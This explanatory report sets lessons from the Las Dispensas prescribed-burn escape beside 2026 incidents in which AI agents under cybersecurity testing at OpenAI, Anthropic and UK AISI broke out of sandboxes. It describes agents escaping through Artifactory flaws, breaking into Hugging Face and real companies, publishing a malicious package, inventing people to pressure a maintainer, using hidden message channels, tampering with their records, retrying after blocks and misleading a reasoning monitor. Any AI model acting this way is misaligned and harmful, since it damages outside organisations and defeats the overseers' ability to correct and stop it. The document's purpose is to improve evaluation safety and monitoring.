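OpenAI learned of its role in the Hugging Face breach on 20 July, nine days after an agent first ran a command on a Hugging Face server. OpenAI's responders had found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face had already cancelled them during its own response.

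Stopping everything took longer. On 20 July, responders blocked ExploitGym from running, removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that the agents had used for messages. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work involving the research model's family was shut down. On 29 July, they found another version of the model still running and shut it down.

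### What OpenAI says failed

OpenAI's main technical explanation is that the sandbox had a weak point in Artifactory, a supporting service. The agents had no direct internet connection, but they could reach Artifactory, which had one. Testing the sandbox had not revealed the previously unknown flaws in Artifactory that the agents combined to get out. OpenAI now plans to use several independent barriers, so that a failure in one doesn't open the others.

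It also blames gaps in monitoring. OpenAI already had monitors that read models' reasoning but did not run them on these tests. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, given how openly the agents wrote about what they were doing. But OpenAI improved its monitoring methods after studying this incident, so detecting it now is weak evidence that they would catch a different one.

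OpenAI traces the agents' behaviour partly to training. Its models had learned to cheat for rewards, persist with tasks that seemed impossible and communicate through unapproved channels. They also adopted goals from other agents too readily. OpenAI now wants to reward models for reporting that a task is broken or stopping safely, because agents in the July test rarely gave up.

The company also acknowledges that its staff should have responded sooner to some of the early warnings. It is writing clearer rules on when to escalate a concern and who can stop a test. Better monitoring alone would not have solved this problem, because the alert of 27 June had already led responders to the right test and to the message board.

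## Deciding whether to start

Before the day of ignition, a federal burn needs a prescription, a complexity rating, a technical review and the administrator's authorisation. On the day, the burn boss completes the go/no-go checklist. The Las Dispensas burn passed all of these checks and still escaped. In 2026, evaluators gave AI agents live internet access in two sets of tests, by mistake in one and on purpose in the other, and agents in both acted against real organisations.

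### The four gates

A planner who considers the limits in a prescription one at a time can underestimate the fire. If the air is only just humid enough, the wind only just light enough and the fuel only just damp enough, the fire may burn much harder than the plan intends. NWCG therefore warns that a burn at the extreme of every limit at once is often outside the prescription, and suggests a grid showing the expected fire behaviour for each combination of weather and fuel. The planner must also predict how fire would behave outside the unit, as far as embers could carry it. NWCG lists failure to do this among the common features of burns that became wildfires.

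The complexity rating combines the risk to whatever the fire could damage with the difficulty of protecting it. The plan's author makes a preliminary rating early, uses it to find problems that the plan can fix, and makes the final rating when the plan is nearly complete. The author should therefore lower the rating only after adding something to the plan that reduces the risk.

The rating also determines the grade of burn boss required. A lower rating makes a burn easier to staff, so a busy district has a reason to prefer one. NWCG describes the rating as a subjective assessment by experienced burn bosses, and the author, the technical reviewer and the administrator must all sign it.

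The technical reviewer marks each element of the plan satisfactory or unsatisfactory, then recommends approval or sends the plan back. NWCG prefers a reviewer who knows the area or has burned in similar fuel, and notes that a complex burn, or one near homes, may need a site visit. But comments are optional on the reviewer's form in NWCG (2021), the burn plan template, so a reviewer can pass every element without giving a reason.

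For the authorisation, the template lists eight points the administrator should discuss with the burn boss or the fire management officer. The first is whether anything has changed since the plan's approval, such as drought, insect damage or new houses nearby. Others include whether the preparation is finished, whether other fires might draw crews away, and when the administrator wants to be told that contingency resources are in use. If conditions change during the authorised period, the burn boss must tell the administrator, and they may need to agree a new authorisation. A written record of the discussion is optional.

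The standard that sets these gates dates from May 2022, and NWCG still listed it as current in April 2026. The National Interagency Fire Center's *Interagency Standards for Fire and Fire Aviation Operations*, issued in May 2026, also refers fire staff to it. NWCG's separate guide to rating complexity dates from July 2017. The district wrote the Las Dispensas plan under the previous edition of the standard, also from July 2017.

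### The go/no-go checklist

The first question on the checklist is whether conditions in or next to the unit, such as drought or the amount of fuel, have changed in ways the prescription didn't account for. It is the only question to which "no" is the reassuring answer. If the burn boss answers "no", they go straight to the main list. If they answer "yes", the burn can proceed only if someone has reviewed the plan and either approved an amendment or decided that it doesn't need one. The form has no space to record who decided that an amendment wasn't needed, or why.

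Some versions of the checklist treat changed conditions differently. NWCG (2025), a checklist available from the Texas A&M Forest Service, starts with the prescription and has no opening question about them. Oregon State University Extension's draft *Prescribed Fire Go/No-Go Checklist* (2022) is stricter than the federal form because any difference between site conditions and the plan stops the burn. That rule is safer when a plan is several years old, but no forest stays exactly the same, so a burn boss in Oregon still has to judge which differences count.

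NWCG's form then lists nine questions. The burn boss confirms that the agency has every permit and clearance and that staff have made every required notification. Someone must also have checked that the preparation in the plan, such as cutting fire lines, is complete or otherwise addressed.

The burn boss then checks the weather. The crew must have every required forecast, the forecasts must be favourable, and conditions must meet every limit in the prescription. The burn must also meet separate limits on smoke.

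The remaining questions are about the crew. All planned people and equipment must be on site and ready to work. The burn boss must have checked that that day's contingency resources are available. Everyone needs a briefing on the objectives, their own assignment, the hazards, the escape routes and the safety zones.

If any of the nine answers is "no", the crew does not light even the test fire. If all nine are "yes", the crew lights it, and the burn boss records the conditions, the location and the result. After seeing the test fire, the burn boss answers the last question, which is whether the burn can follow the plan and meet its objective. NWCG warns that a test fire in a cool or damp spot, or early in the day, can make the main burn look easier than it will be.

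The checklist requires the burn boss to record evidence only for the test fire. For every other item a circled "yes" is enough, even though it may be truthful and still offer little protection. The contingency crews for Las Dispensas, for instance, could count as available even though they were nearly two hours away.

### How Las Dispensas passed every gate

The facts behind each gate help explain how the U.S. Forest Service reviewers could find that the plan was consistent with policy and also that six of its elements contributed to the escape.

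The prescription only just allowed the burn. Staff sampled the fuel on 3 April and found it drier than in earlier samples. Forecasts for 6 April predicted much drier air than on recent days, with conditions near the high end of the plan's range. The National Weather Service had issued warnings of dangerous fire weather for other zones that day, though not for the one containing the burn. None of this broke a limit, so the burn boss could reasonably answer "yes".

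The complexity rating was less reliable than it looked. Planners lowered risk ratings without adding any mitigation to justify the change, and they dropped a stated need for water. On the day of the burn, the crew's small water vehicle nearly ran out of water.

The district ranger approved the plan again in October 2021, when its technical review was nearly two years old. Thinning in 2008 had left as much as 20 to 25 tons of fuel per acre in places, and contractors left more debris near the fire lines in the summer of 2021. The second approval was a chance to check the plan against the changed forest, but the plan kept the same weaknesses.

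Before signing the authorisation, the burn boss and the ranger considered the drought, as the template prompted them to, but they wrongly counted on recent snow to offset it. The winter snowpack had started late and melted early, and the benefit of the last snowfall soon disappeared.

According to the reviewers, the Forest Service trains burn staff mainly to write plans and carry them out in line with policy. Tools for deeper analysis of fuel and weather were available, but staff didn't routinely use them, and few people could interpret the results. This convincingly explains how so many people could approve the burn. Several signatures add little safety if everyone who signs holds the same mistaken belief about how dry the forest is and nobody has to test it.

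### The 2022 reforms

Moore paused all Forest Service prescribed burning on 20 May 2022. In September, the agency's national review changed the approvals needed to start a burn. Before a unit could use an existing plan, a technical reviewer had to approve the plan and its complexity analysis again, and the administrator had to certify that both matched current conditions. Each authorisation now lasted only 24 hours, which ruled out a month-long window like the one at Las Dispensas.

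The agency also told burn bosses to record on site that everything in the authorisation was still valid, and to consider how pressure, fatigue and inexperience might affect the crew. Administrators had to be on their unit for every high-complexity burn.

These changes deal well with old plans and old approvals. They do less to prevent shared mistakes, because a reviewer who looks at the same recent snow may draw the same conclusion from it. They also apply only to the Forest Service, and the national standard still lets other agencies authorise a burn for a period of days or weeks.

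GAO concluded in 2024 that the Forest Service was not yet fully following leading practices for carrying out such reforms. This finding concerns how the agency managed the change, and doesn't settle whether burn bosses now turn down burns they would have lit in 2022.

### Anthropic's tests with an accidental internet connection

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described the accidental connection in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. The six runs affected three organisations, and the earliest incidents dated from April.

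All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises in an environment run by Irregular, the same partner that had reported a similar problem to OpenAI. Anthropic told Claude in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access. But the test machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither company knew it.

In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and found a real company with the same name online. It extracted credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, but it didn't stop for that reason.

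In another run, Claude Mythos 5 read instructions telling a fictional company's developers to install a software package that didn't exist. It set out to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. It needed an email address to open an account, and a phone number to get the email address. It tried and failed to get money for the phone number, but eventually found an email provider that worked. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of these was at a security company, and Claude used that company's credentials to go further into its infrastructure.

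In the remaining run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

The false statement about the internet made matters worse. Mythos 5 reasoned early in its run that publishing the package would be unacceptable on the real internet, but persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. Anthropic at first called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment (how well their aims and conduct match what their developers intend). A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) put more weight on the models' behaviour, citing their motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The later view fits the evidence better, because a wrong description of the network can't explain why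 Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that its target was real. Still, the models could not have reached any of the three organisations if the connection had been closed.

Anthropic acknowledged that it might have found the problem if it had carefully checked every possible internet connection before the tests. It had relied largely on a single defence, the configuration of the environment.

### The UK tests with deliberate internet access

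UK AISI chose to leave the connection open. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes an evaluation that compared two simulated networks, using seven models over 122 runs.

In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the scope of the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, it tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents reused its accounts and materials. AISI found no evidence that the actions caused harm outside the test, but it acknowledged that several came close to causing harm.

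AISI found unsanctioned actions in ten of 122 runs, or about one in twelve. For Mythos 5 alone, it was nine runs in 43, or about one in five. GAO's figure for prescribed burns is roughly one in 1,160, but GAO counted only declared wildfires, whereas AISI counted any unsanctioned action, so the comparison makes the fire agencies look safer than they would under the same standard. Anthropic's rate is far lower than AISI's, at six runs in 141,006, but Anthropic counted only runs in which Claude gained access to a real organisation's systems. AISI's and Anthropic's rates differ so much that an evaluator can't learn much about the risk of the next test from an average across many tests.

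Allowing internet access had once been reasonable. The UK's AISI explained that it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced. The people behind the Las Dispensas plan also relied on an approval they had given under easier conditions. AISI had less time to notice that conditions had changed, because models can change a great deal in a few months.

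Other parts of the set-up added to the risk. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within its intended scope. This only partly explains the behavior, since some agents went out of scope even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge as intended. According to OpenAI, the prompt identified the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems they weren't, but the agents had no explicit rules for using the open internet. The institute's technical report listed five possible contributing factors, including the internet access and the disabled safeguards, according to the legal news service Out-Law.

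### New rules for starting a test

Anthropic paused its cybersecurity evaluations and then resumed them under new rules. It also asked outside organisations to follow these rules when they test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. Under the rules, the sandbox has no internet access by default, and its only outside connection is to the model. Evaluators should verify this before every evaluation.

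Evaluators should also have the model under test look for weaknesses in the sandbox, first by analysing its configuration and then by trying to escape. They should run the escape trial under close human supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. They should tell the model to stop and report if it gets out.

Two more rules address what went wrong. Evaluators should confirm that each challenge is solvable, because agents facing an impossible task tend to look for other routes. They should also write the test's limits into the prompt as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet." That instruction still applies if someone has left a connection open, whereas the statement "You do not have internet access" would be false. Evaluators must also monitor each run live and end it if the agent goes out of scope.

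AISI will now require a justification for internet access instead of allowing it by default. It is adding finer network controls and live monitoring to its simulated networks, as well as checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route. On 4 August, OpenAI announced a review of how it approves outside tests, including requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, but had not yet set out new rules.

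Checks are needed before each test, as Anthropic's own records make clear. When it examined recent internal evaluations, it found several misconfigured sandboxes that models had made use of, although none of these cases compromised a system outside the sandbox.

The published rules are more specific about what to check before a test than about who can refuse to let it start. Anthropic asks for verification before every evaluation but doesn't name the person who must be satisfied. AISI doesn't specify who will judge a justification for internet access, or how long an approval will last. Fire agencies specify both who approves a burn and how long the approval lasts, and evaluators could adopt their rules with little effort.

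### An illustrative checklist for an agent cybersecurity test

The checklist below is an illustration, and no organisation has adopted it. It combines the structure of the burn checklist with the new AI rules and the failures of 2026. The test lead takes the burn boss's role, and the authorising manager takes the agency administrator's. The reviewer is someone qualified to run the test who didn't design it. Every item except the escape trial needs evidence from the day of the test. The trial takes longer, so its evidence can be older, but it must cover the current model and sandbox.

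| Question | Evidence required | Who can say no |
|---|---|---|
| Has anything changed since approval? | A comparison of today's model, tools, safeguards, computing budget and network with the approved ones. The reviewer must clear any difference in writing. | Reviewer |
| Is the authorisation valid? | A signed form that names the model and tasks and expires within 24 hours. | Authorising manager |
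| Is the network closed? | A log of failed attempts, made today from inside the sandbox, to reach an outside address. A statement that the network is closed doesn't count. | Network engineer outside the test team |
| Can a supporting service get out? | A list of every service the agents can reach, with the result of an attempt to reach the internet through each one. | Network engineer outside the test team |
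| If internet access is deliberate, is it necessary? | A written reason, a list of permitted addresses and a failed attempt to reach an address not on the list. | Authorising manager |
| Has this model tried to escape this sandbox? | A record of supervised attempts inside a second sandbox, with every weakness fixed and tested again. | Reviewer |
| Can an agent solve each task as intended? | A known solution that works today in the same environment. | Reviewer |
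| Are the limits clear? | The exact prompt, with targets and forbidden actions, and a search showing that no fictional target shares its name with a real domain. | Reviewer |
| Do both organisations understand the set-up in the same way? | One description of the network, signed by the laboratory and its testing partner. | Either organisation |
| Will someone notice an escape and stop it? | A harmless forbidden action staged today, the alert it caused, and the time the person on duty took to stop the run. | Person on duty |
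| After a small trial run, should the full test start? | Records of the trial, read by a person. | Test lead, or anyone named above |

The network check would almost certainly have stopped the Irregular tests. If an engineer had tried to open an outside website from one of the test machines, the site would have loaded, and the answer to the check would have been "no". The shared description of the network might have exposed the misunderstanding even earlier.

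That check would not have helped at UK AISI, where everyone knew the connection was open. The useful questions there are whether anything had changed since the last approval and whether the agents needed the whole internet. If they only had to download tools, a short list of permitted addresses might have been enough. Such a list makes the test less realistic, since a human attacker has no such limit, and its score may understate what the model could do.

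The OpenAI test is the hardest case. Its containers had no direct internet connection, so a simple attempt to reach an outside address could have failed and produced a false "yes". The list of supporting services would have identified Artifactory as a link to the internet, but OpenAI had added that link on purpose and could have approved it again. An escape trial by the same model would have been more likely to find the flaws in Artifactory. It could still have missed them, because a short trial with a few agents searches far less thoroughly than tens of thousands of agents working for days, so Anthropic's advice to run such trials at length is sensible.

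Some items would make an evaluation less informative. For example, requiring a working solution for every task would have removed the 198 ExploitGym tasks that no OpenAI model had solved, except any that a person or another model had solved. Some of those may be impossible, so evaluators would lose little by dropping them, but others may be very hard and therefore useful for measuring the strongest models. An evaluator who wants to keep an unsolved task could run it separately, with no route to the internet through any service.

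Staff who have the right to say no also have to be able to use it in practice. At Las Dispensas, crew members with doubts accepted the assignment anyway. NWCG recommends that burn bosses hear from the holding and firing staff before giving the go-ahead, and end the briefing by asking the staff what it left out. A test lead can do the same, but a network engineer whose manager needs the results by Friday may still find it hard to object. It would help if the engineer reported to someone other than that manager and could stop the test without proving that an escape was likely.

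Software could run most of these checks in minutes, so evaluators can repeat them more often than a fire crew could. The question about changes is harder to automate because, even if software can detect that a test will use a newer model, a person has to decide whether the old approval still makes sense for it.

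## Readings, trigger points and the decision to stop

During a burn, the burn boss has to keep deciding whether the crew should continue lighting. That decision depends on readings of the weather and the fire, and on limits that determine what to do when a reading gets worse. At Las Dispensas, some readings were wrong, others had no limit, and the crew missed a trigger point for taking more readings.

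### The test fire

NWCG requires a test fire to represent the unit and be easy to control, but these requirements can conflict. The Las Dispensas crew favoured control, lighting theirs on top of the knob because there was little heavy fuel there and they thought they could easily put it out. According to the U.S. Forest Service reviewers, people on the burn described the spot as "scabby" and said the fire took time to react. The crew then moved downslope, where there was heavier debris from the previous year's fire line work.

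During the test fire, flames climbed from heavy fuel into the crown of a tree. This was a useful warning, because the crew could have inferred that it would happen more often in the heavier fuel below.

### The humidity readings

The plan set a minimum relative humidity of 12 per cent. The forecast for 6 April put the day's lowest humidity at 9 to 13 per cent, mostly below that limit. The air was much damper when the crew lit the test fire, which helps explain the burn boss's "yes" on the morning checklist. But that "yes" is harder to defend for humidity than for the other limits, because the crew planned to keep lighting into the afternoon.

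A lookout took hourly readings with a handheld electronic instrument, mostly from a separate ridge. The lookout also recorded the air temperature and the wet-bulb temperature, which is the reading from a wet thermometer that evaporation cools more in drier air. The reviewers used the two temperatures and standard tables to recalculate the humidity. The log also gave the probability of ignition, the chance that an ember starts a fire where it lands.

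| Time | Recorded humidity | Recalculated humidity | Probability of ignition | What the crew was doing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11:00 | 30% | 30% | 40% | Getting into place |
| 12:00 | 25% | 24% | 50% | Watching the test fire |
| 13:00 | 22% | 11% | 60% | Alpha starting to light |
| 14:00 | 23% | 23% | 60% | Both groups lighting |
| 15:00 | 18% | 13% | 70% | Bravo pausing after a spot fire |
| 16:00 | 10% | 6% | 70% | All lighting stopped |

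The reviewers wrote that the instrument's values were nearly 10 per cent too high, which describes the 13:00 reading better than the whole day. Across the nine readings from 11:00 to 19:00, the average gap between the recorded and recalculated figures was less than three percentage points, and at 17:00 the recorded figure was the lower of the two.

The recalculated figures are also uncertain. They drop from 24 to 11 per cent in an hour and then return to 23, which could mean that one of the 13:00 temperatures was wrong. The plan also required the crew to record the dew point, but they did not, so the reviewers could not trace the errors. The reviewers did find that the Alpha firing boss's observations were closer to the recalculated values than to the lookout's.

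The lookout's log first shows humidity below the plan's minimum at 16:00, just after the crew had stopped lighting, so the crew had no clear reason from their own readings to stop while stopping could still help. If the recalculated figures are right, humidity was below the minimum at 13:00 and only one point above it at 15:00, before Bravo resumed.

Other readings were worsening, but the prescription set no limits for them. The probability of ignition rose from 40 to 70 per cent. Staff had also sampled the moisture in living needles, measured as the weight of water relative to dry weight. Between 16 March and 3 April the average for four kinds of conifer fell from 113 to 94 per cent, which made it easier for a ground fire to climb into the treetops. The plan required these samples but did not specify what result should change the staff's decision.

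### How a trigger point works

A trigger point links a reading or event to an action agreed on beforehand. NWCG's planning standard divides each trigger point into fields and fills them in for an imaginary burn near a housing development.

| Field | What the planner writes | NWCG's example |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | What has to happen | Trees torch, embers cross a river and a road, and fire takes hold on the far side |
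| Intent | What the action should protect | Control the spot fires within 12 hours so that they don't reach the houses |
| Action | What people should do | Hold the fire along a ridge, decide whether to keep lighting, and talk to the sheriff about evacuation |
| Resources | The people and equipment needed | Two fire engines, at least ten firefighters and a bulldozer for the holding work |
| Time limit | How soon the action must start or help must arrive | One to two hours for the crews, immediately for the decision on lighting, and two hours for the sheriff |
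| Consequence (optional) | What happens if nobody acts | The fire threatens the houses within 24 hours |
| Person responsible | Who must carry out each action | The holding supervisor, the burn boss or the district ranger, depending on the action |

The planner also leaves space to record when each action starts. NWCG stresses anticipation because a crew that waits until the fire forces it to act may act too late. NWCG also warns planners against writing a trigger for every possible event. Its advice to begin actions with the word "consider" is less helpful for urgent actions, since a crew can consider stopping and then carry on.

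The Las Dispensas trigger required the crew to take weather readings every half hour instead of every hour if humidity fell close to 12 per cent, or if wind stayed near 8 miles per hour for 20 minutes. The reviewers found no record that the crew did this.

Following this trigger might not have changed the outcome. The terms "close to" and "near" were vague, and the trigger required only more readings, presumably with the same instrument. In the lookout's log, humidity clearly met the condition only at 16:00. The recalculated figures met it at 13:00 and 15:00, so the crew should have had a reading at 15:30, 15 minutes before Bravo resumed lighting. But that reading might also have been too high. A stronger trigger would have paused lighting at, say, 15 per cent until someone checked the humidity with a second instrument.

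Breaking a limit in the prescription doesn't automatically end a burn. NWCG requires the burn boss to judge whether the fire is still controllable and can meet its objectives, and to act on that judgement. The Las Dispensas crew planned to stop lighting and build a check line, a line inside the unit where they could halt the fire, but that afternoon they were still looking for a place to put it. At 15:30 the holding boss reported that a ridge would do, although it would take some work. NWCG advises planners of longer burns to choose such lines before ignition, when the crew has no spot fires to deal with.

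### Declaring a wildfire

Under the federal standard, officials must declare all or part of a prescribed burn a wildfire if it meets either of two criteria:

- Conditions have gone outside the prescription, and the holding and contingency actions can't secure the fire by the end of the next burning period (the part of the day when fire spreads fastest).
- The fire has left the project area or is likely to, the contingency actions have failed or are likely to fail, and crews can't contain the fire by the end of the next burning period.

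The burn plan names who may declare the burn a wildfire. The burn boss and the agency administrator can also decide that other problems they can't control justify a declaration.

Under both criteria, officials have to ask whether the available people and equipment can still regain control, regardless of how much land has burned. They don't have to wait for the fire to cross its boundary before making a declaration, and it's harder for them to put one off because the fire is still small.

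The final decision at Las Dispensas came promptly, about half an hour after the burn boss asked for contingency crews. The earlier decision to resume lighting was weaker. The holding boss's report of no new spot fires showed that the last problem was under control, but not whether another had become more likely. The reviewers mention no agreed condition for resuming.

### Why crews carry on

The *2012 Escaped Prescribed Fire Review Summary* (2023) opens with a quotation from someone involved in another escape, the Box Creek burn: "I was looking for a reason to do it, not a reason not to". The speaker adds that there were plenty of reasons not to burn.

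Fire agencies have tried to explain this habit with research on high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers, which do dangerous work with few serious accidents. The USDA Forest Service's *Managing the Unexpected in Prescribed Fire and Fire Use Operations* (2004) records a workshop on whether fire managers should adopt those organisations' methods. The Las Dispensas reviewers relied on Dether and Black's *Learning from escaped prescribed fires* (2006).

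Two ideas from this research are especially relevant. People with a "preoccupation with failure" treat a small surprise as a sign that the plan may be wrong. People with "sensitivity to operations" keep comparing the plan with what is happening. Without these habits, a crew may treat each spot fire as a separate problem and take each one it puts out as evidence that the burn is under control.

Pressure to burn can make this worse. In *Assessing High Reliability Practices in the Wildland Fire Community* (2008), Black, Sutcliffe and colleagues described a "growing chorus" calling for agencies to put more fire on the ground, and argued that this posed a serious organisational challenge.

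Much of what happened at Las Dispensas fits this pattern, including the backlog, the pressure to get the work done, the doubts people set aside, and the spot fires the crew kept containing before continuing the burn.

Other evidence fits the pressure explanation less well. Early in the afternoon, two firing bosses and the holding boss agreed not to rush the lighting, and they didn't expect to finish the unit that day. Bravo paused on its own initiative, and the burn boss recommended a declaration without hesitation. A crew determined to finish no matter what would probably have behaved differently. Faulty readings, poor radio contact and the lack of a condition for resuming explain what happened that afternoon at least as well as pressure does.

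The theory is also easy to apply after an escape, when everyone knows which signals mattered. Crews on successful burns probably see spot fires and torching trees too. NWCG requires a review after a wildfire declaration but only encourages one after a routine burn, so there is much less evidence about warning signs on burns that didn't escape. Without that evidence, nobody can say how strong a warning the first few spot fires were.

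Some remedies would help whichever explanation is right. NWCG suggests that, before the burn, the team imagine the burn has already failed and explain why. It suggests including people of different ranks and specialties, down to the most junior crew member. The Las Dispensas reviewers suggested that firing and holding bosses put their agreement with the test fire or the go/no-go decision in writing. They also recommended requiring the district to get permission from a higher office when the forecast reaches certain danger thresholds. That would give part of the decision to someone with less stake in finishing the burn.

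### The alert of 27 June

OpenAI's responders faced a similar decision two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, when they traced scanning inside the research network to ExploitGym but advised that the test did not have to stop. They had also found that agents were using Artifactory to reach other systems.

OpenAI's technical report gives no reason for this advice. A plausible explanation is that tracing the activity to a hacking test made it less alarming, because evaluators expect agents in such a test to scan networks. But these agents were scanning the wrong network, and knowing who was responsible did not make that safe. Similarly, knowing what had caused one spot fire at Las Dispensas did not make another less likely.

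Two days later, agents used their administrator control of Artifactory to run plugins on it for the first time, which gave them a lasting way to execute commands. Stopping the test on 27 June would have prevented that step and another week of activity. It might not have prevented the July attack, because the agents later got out through a different flaw, and the research model had already learned some of the behaviour in training. Still, staff would have had more time to ask why agents in separate containers could communicate.

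OpenAI has since made pausing the default response to its most serious alerts. These alerts page the safety, security and research teams, who have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alert is a false positive. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI is also building a way to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the page.

This rule is close to a fire agency's trigger point, and it could have changed the decision on 27 June if that alert had counted as serious enough. But its effect depends on what OpenAI means by a false positive. Responders might dismiss an alert because the activity comes from an approved test, even if the agents have gone beyond what the test allows. The rule would be safer if it defined a false positive as an alert for activity that did not happen or was within the test's written limits.

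Anthropic reported in its August account that human reviewers had also sometimes dismissed valid flags on flawed training environments as false positives, which kept those environments in use longer. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

### What the monitors could see

OpenAI's monitoring of model reasoning had focused on its staff's use of coding agents and didn't cover the ExploitGym runs. The company now aims to monitor every workload where a model can use tools.

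Monitoring a hacking test takes more than switching on an existing monitor. Anthropic applied the classifiers from one of its released models to the actions in three of its incidents. The classifiers flagged more than 40 per cent of the turns in each, including many before the agent had reached the internet. They are designed to block hacking, so they would have stopped the test itself. A useful monitor has to distinguish an attack on the test's target from an attack on anyone else, so Anthropic asks evaluators to give the monitor the scope of the exercise.

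A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning can be misled by it. Anthropic tested one of its after-the-fact monitors on the run in which Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. The monitor treated the model's repeated claim that it was in a simulation as true, and flagged only about 1 per cent of its actions. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the instructions, the actions and their results, it flagged about 50 per cent.

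Withholding the model's reasoning from the monitor doesn't work in every case. In the incident involving Anthropic's internal research model, the monitor raised a flag because the model had noticed the harm and written about it. The actions and results alone did not reveal the harm. Evaluators could therefore run one monitor with the reasoning and another without it, and have a person review any run on which the two disagree. The Las Dispensas reviewers found the humidity errors in a similar way, by comparing the instrument's figure with one they calculated separately.

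That comparison was possible because the lookout had recorded the temperatures as well as the humidity. Evaluators need raw records too, and the agent must not be able to change them. The agents that Wijk and colleagues studied had tried to tamper with their records, though according to OpenAI they wrote openly about the deception in their reasoning. A network record kept outside the sandbox would help even if a future agent were less open about its deception.

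### Stopping a run as it happens

Before the summer of 2026, Anthropic watched some high-risk evaluations live, but it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It has since built a classifier to detect when an agent aggressively probes its sandbox, tries to escape or unexpectedly gains internet access. When the classifier flags such behavior, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

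In later tests, Anthropic found that its live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in its incidents. But both these monitors and OpenAI's improved monitoring may do less well against an unfamiliar kind of escape.

Ending the task is important because some agents keep trying after a block. Anthropic tested another safeguard, which refuses dangerous actions but lets the agent continue. It would have refused 66 per cent of the actions in the Mythos 5 incident, 55 per cent of Opus 4.7's and only 7 per cent of the research model's. The last figure may be low because the research model's run looked so much like an ordinary hacking exercise. In a limited number of replays, Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real company after a block, but Mythos 5 often tried a similar action by another route.

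Evaluators also can't count on agents to stop themselves. The research model stopped when it identified its target as real. But it stopped in only about one in twenty of Anthropic's reruns from that point.

Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. The model recognised that it could no longer complete the task and tried to abort, but a configuration error made the command fail. It tried to give up seven more times. Between attempts, it looked for other ways to finish the task, broke into a third party's machine and read someone's personal information. The model was still at fault for attacking a system without questioning whether it had permission, but a working abort command would probably have ended the run before the attack.

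### Two trigger points for an agent test

The trigger points below apply the federal fields to a test that should have no internet access. They are illustrations, including the time limits, and no organisation has adopted them.

| Field | Trigger 1: pause the run | Trigger 2: end the run |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | An agent scans or tries to log in to a system outside its task, or leaves a message for another agent without permission. Losing the monitor or the network record also counts. | An agent reaches any outside address, gains administrator control of anything except its assigned target, or uses a real person's or company's credentials. |
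| Intent | Find out what is happening while the agents are still contained. | Protect people and systems outside the test. |
| Action | Freeze every agent that shares a service with the first one. Start no new agents. Compare the agents' records with the outside network record. | Stop every agent in the test. Disconnect the shared services, cancel their credentials and save the records. |
| Resources | A control that freezes all the agents at once, a person on duty and a network engineer. | An automatic shutdown, a separate manual one, and a person on duty who can use it. |
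| Time limit | Freeze within one minute. End the run if nobody has cleared it within 30 minutes. | Shut down within one minute. Use the manual control if any agent is still running after that. |
| If nobody acts | Agents may share what they learn and find a way out. | Agents may break into other organisations' systems. |
| Person responsible | The person on duty confirms the freeze. A reviewer from outside the test team decides whether to resume. | The person on duty, without asking anyone. The authorising manager hears about it afterwards. |

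Before a test resumes after Trigger 1, the reviewer should have a written explanation of the event, evidence that the team has fixed the cause, and a working monitor. "It was only the test agents" would not be enough. After Trigger 2, the test cannot resume, and the team would need a new authorisation. Nobody should debate whether the agent meant harm until every agent has stopped.

On 27 June, the scanning and the message board in the OpenAI test would have set off Trigger 1. Trigger 2 would have ended the run a day earlier, when agents took administrator control of Artifactory. If OpenAI had still gone ahead with the July runs, Trigger 2 would have applied again shortly after midnight on 8 July, when an agent reached an outside website. That was more than three and a half days before an agent first ran a command on a Hugging Face server. These dates assume that a monitor would have noticed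 each event immediately, which OpenAI's did not.

Trigger 2 would also have ended Anthropic's runs at the first outside connection. It would need to be changed for a test that deliberately allows internet access, like the one at the UK's AI Security Institute. Evaluators there could replace "any outside address" with "any address not on an approved list". If they allow the whole internet, the monitor has to judge whether each action is within the test's scope, which is much less reliable than checking an address.

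The main drawback is false alarms. With thousands of agents trying odd things in a hacking test, Trigger 1 could pause the run so often that staff start clearing alerts without reading them. Evaluators could narrow the condition after seeing which alerts prove harmless, but they should do so between runs, when nobody is waiting for a result. Deciding to stop is at least easier for them than for a burn boss, because frozen agents do nothing while people investigate, whereas a fire keeps burning after the crew stops lighting it.

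### What a small pilot run can show

A pilot run with a few agents is the obvious equivalent of a test fire, and it is good for finding faults in the set-up. Evaluators can check whether the network is closed and whether an alert reaches the person on duty, and they need only one agent to discover that an abort command fails.

A pilot gives much less information about rare behaviour. If 20 agents act independently and none escapes, the true escape rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, a run of 1,000 agents would produce about 140 escapes. Evaluators would need to see roughly 3,000 agents run without an escape to rule out a rate above one in a thousand with the same confidence. Even at exactly one in a thousand, a run of 1,000 agents has a 63 per cent chance of at least one escape.

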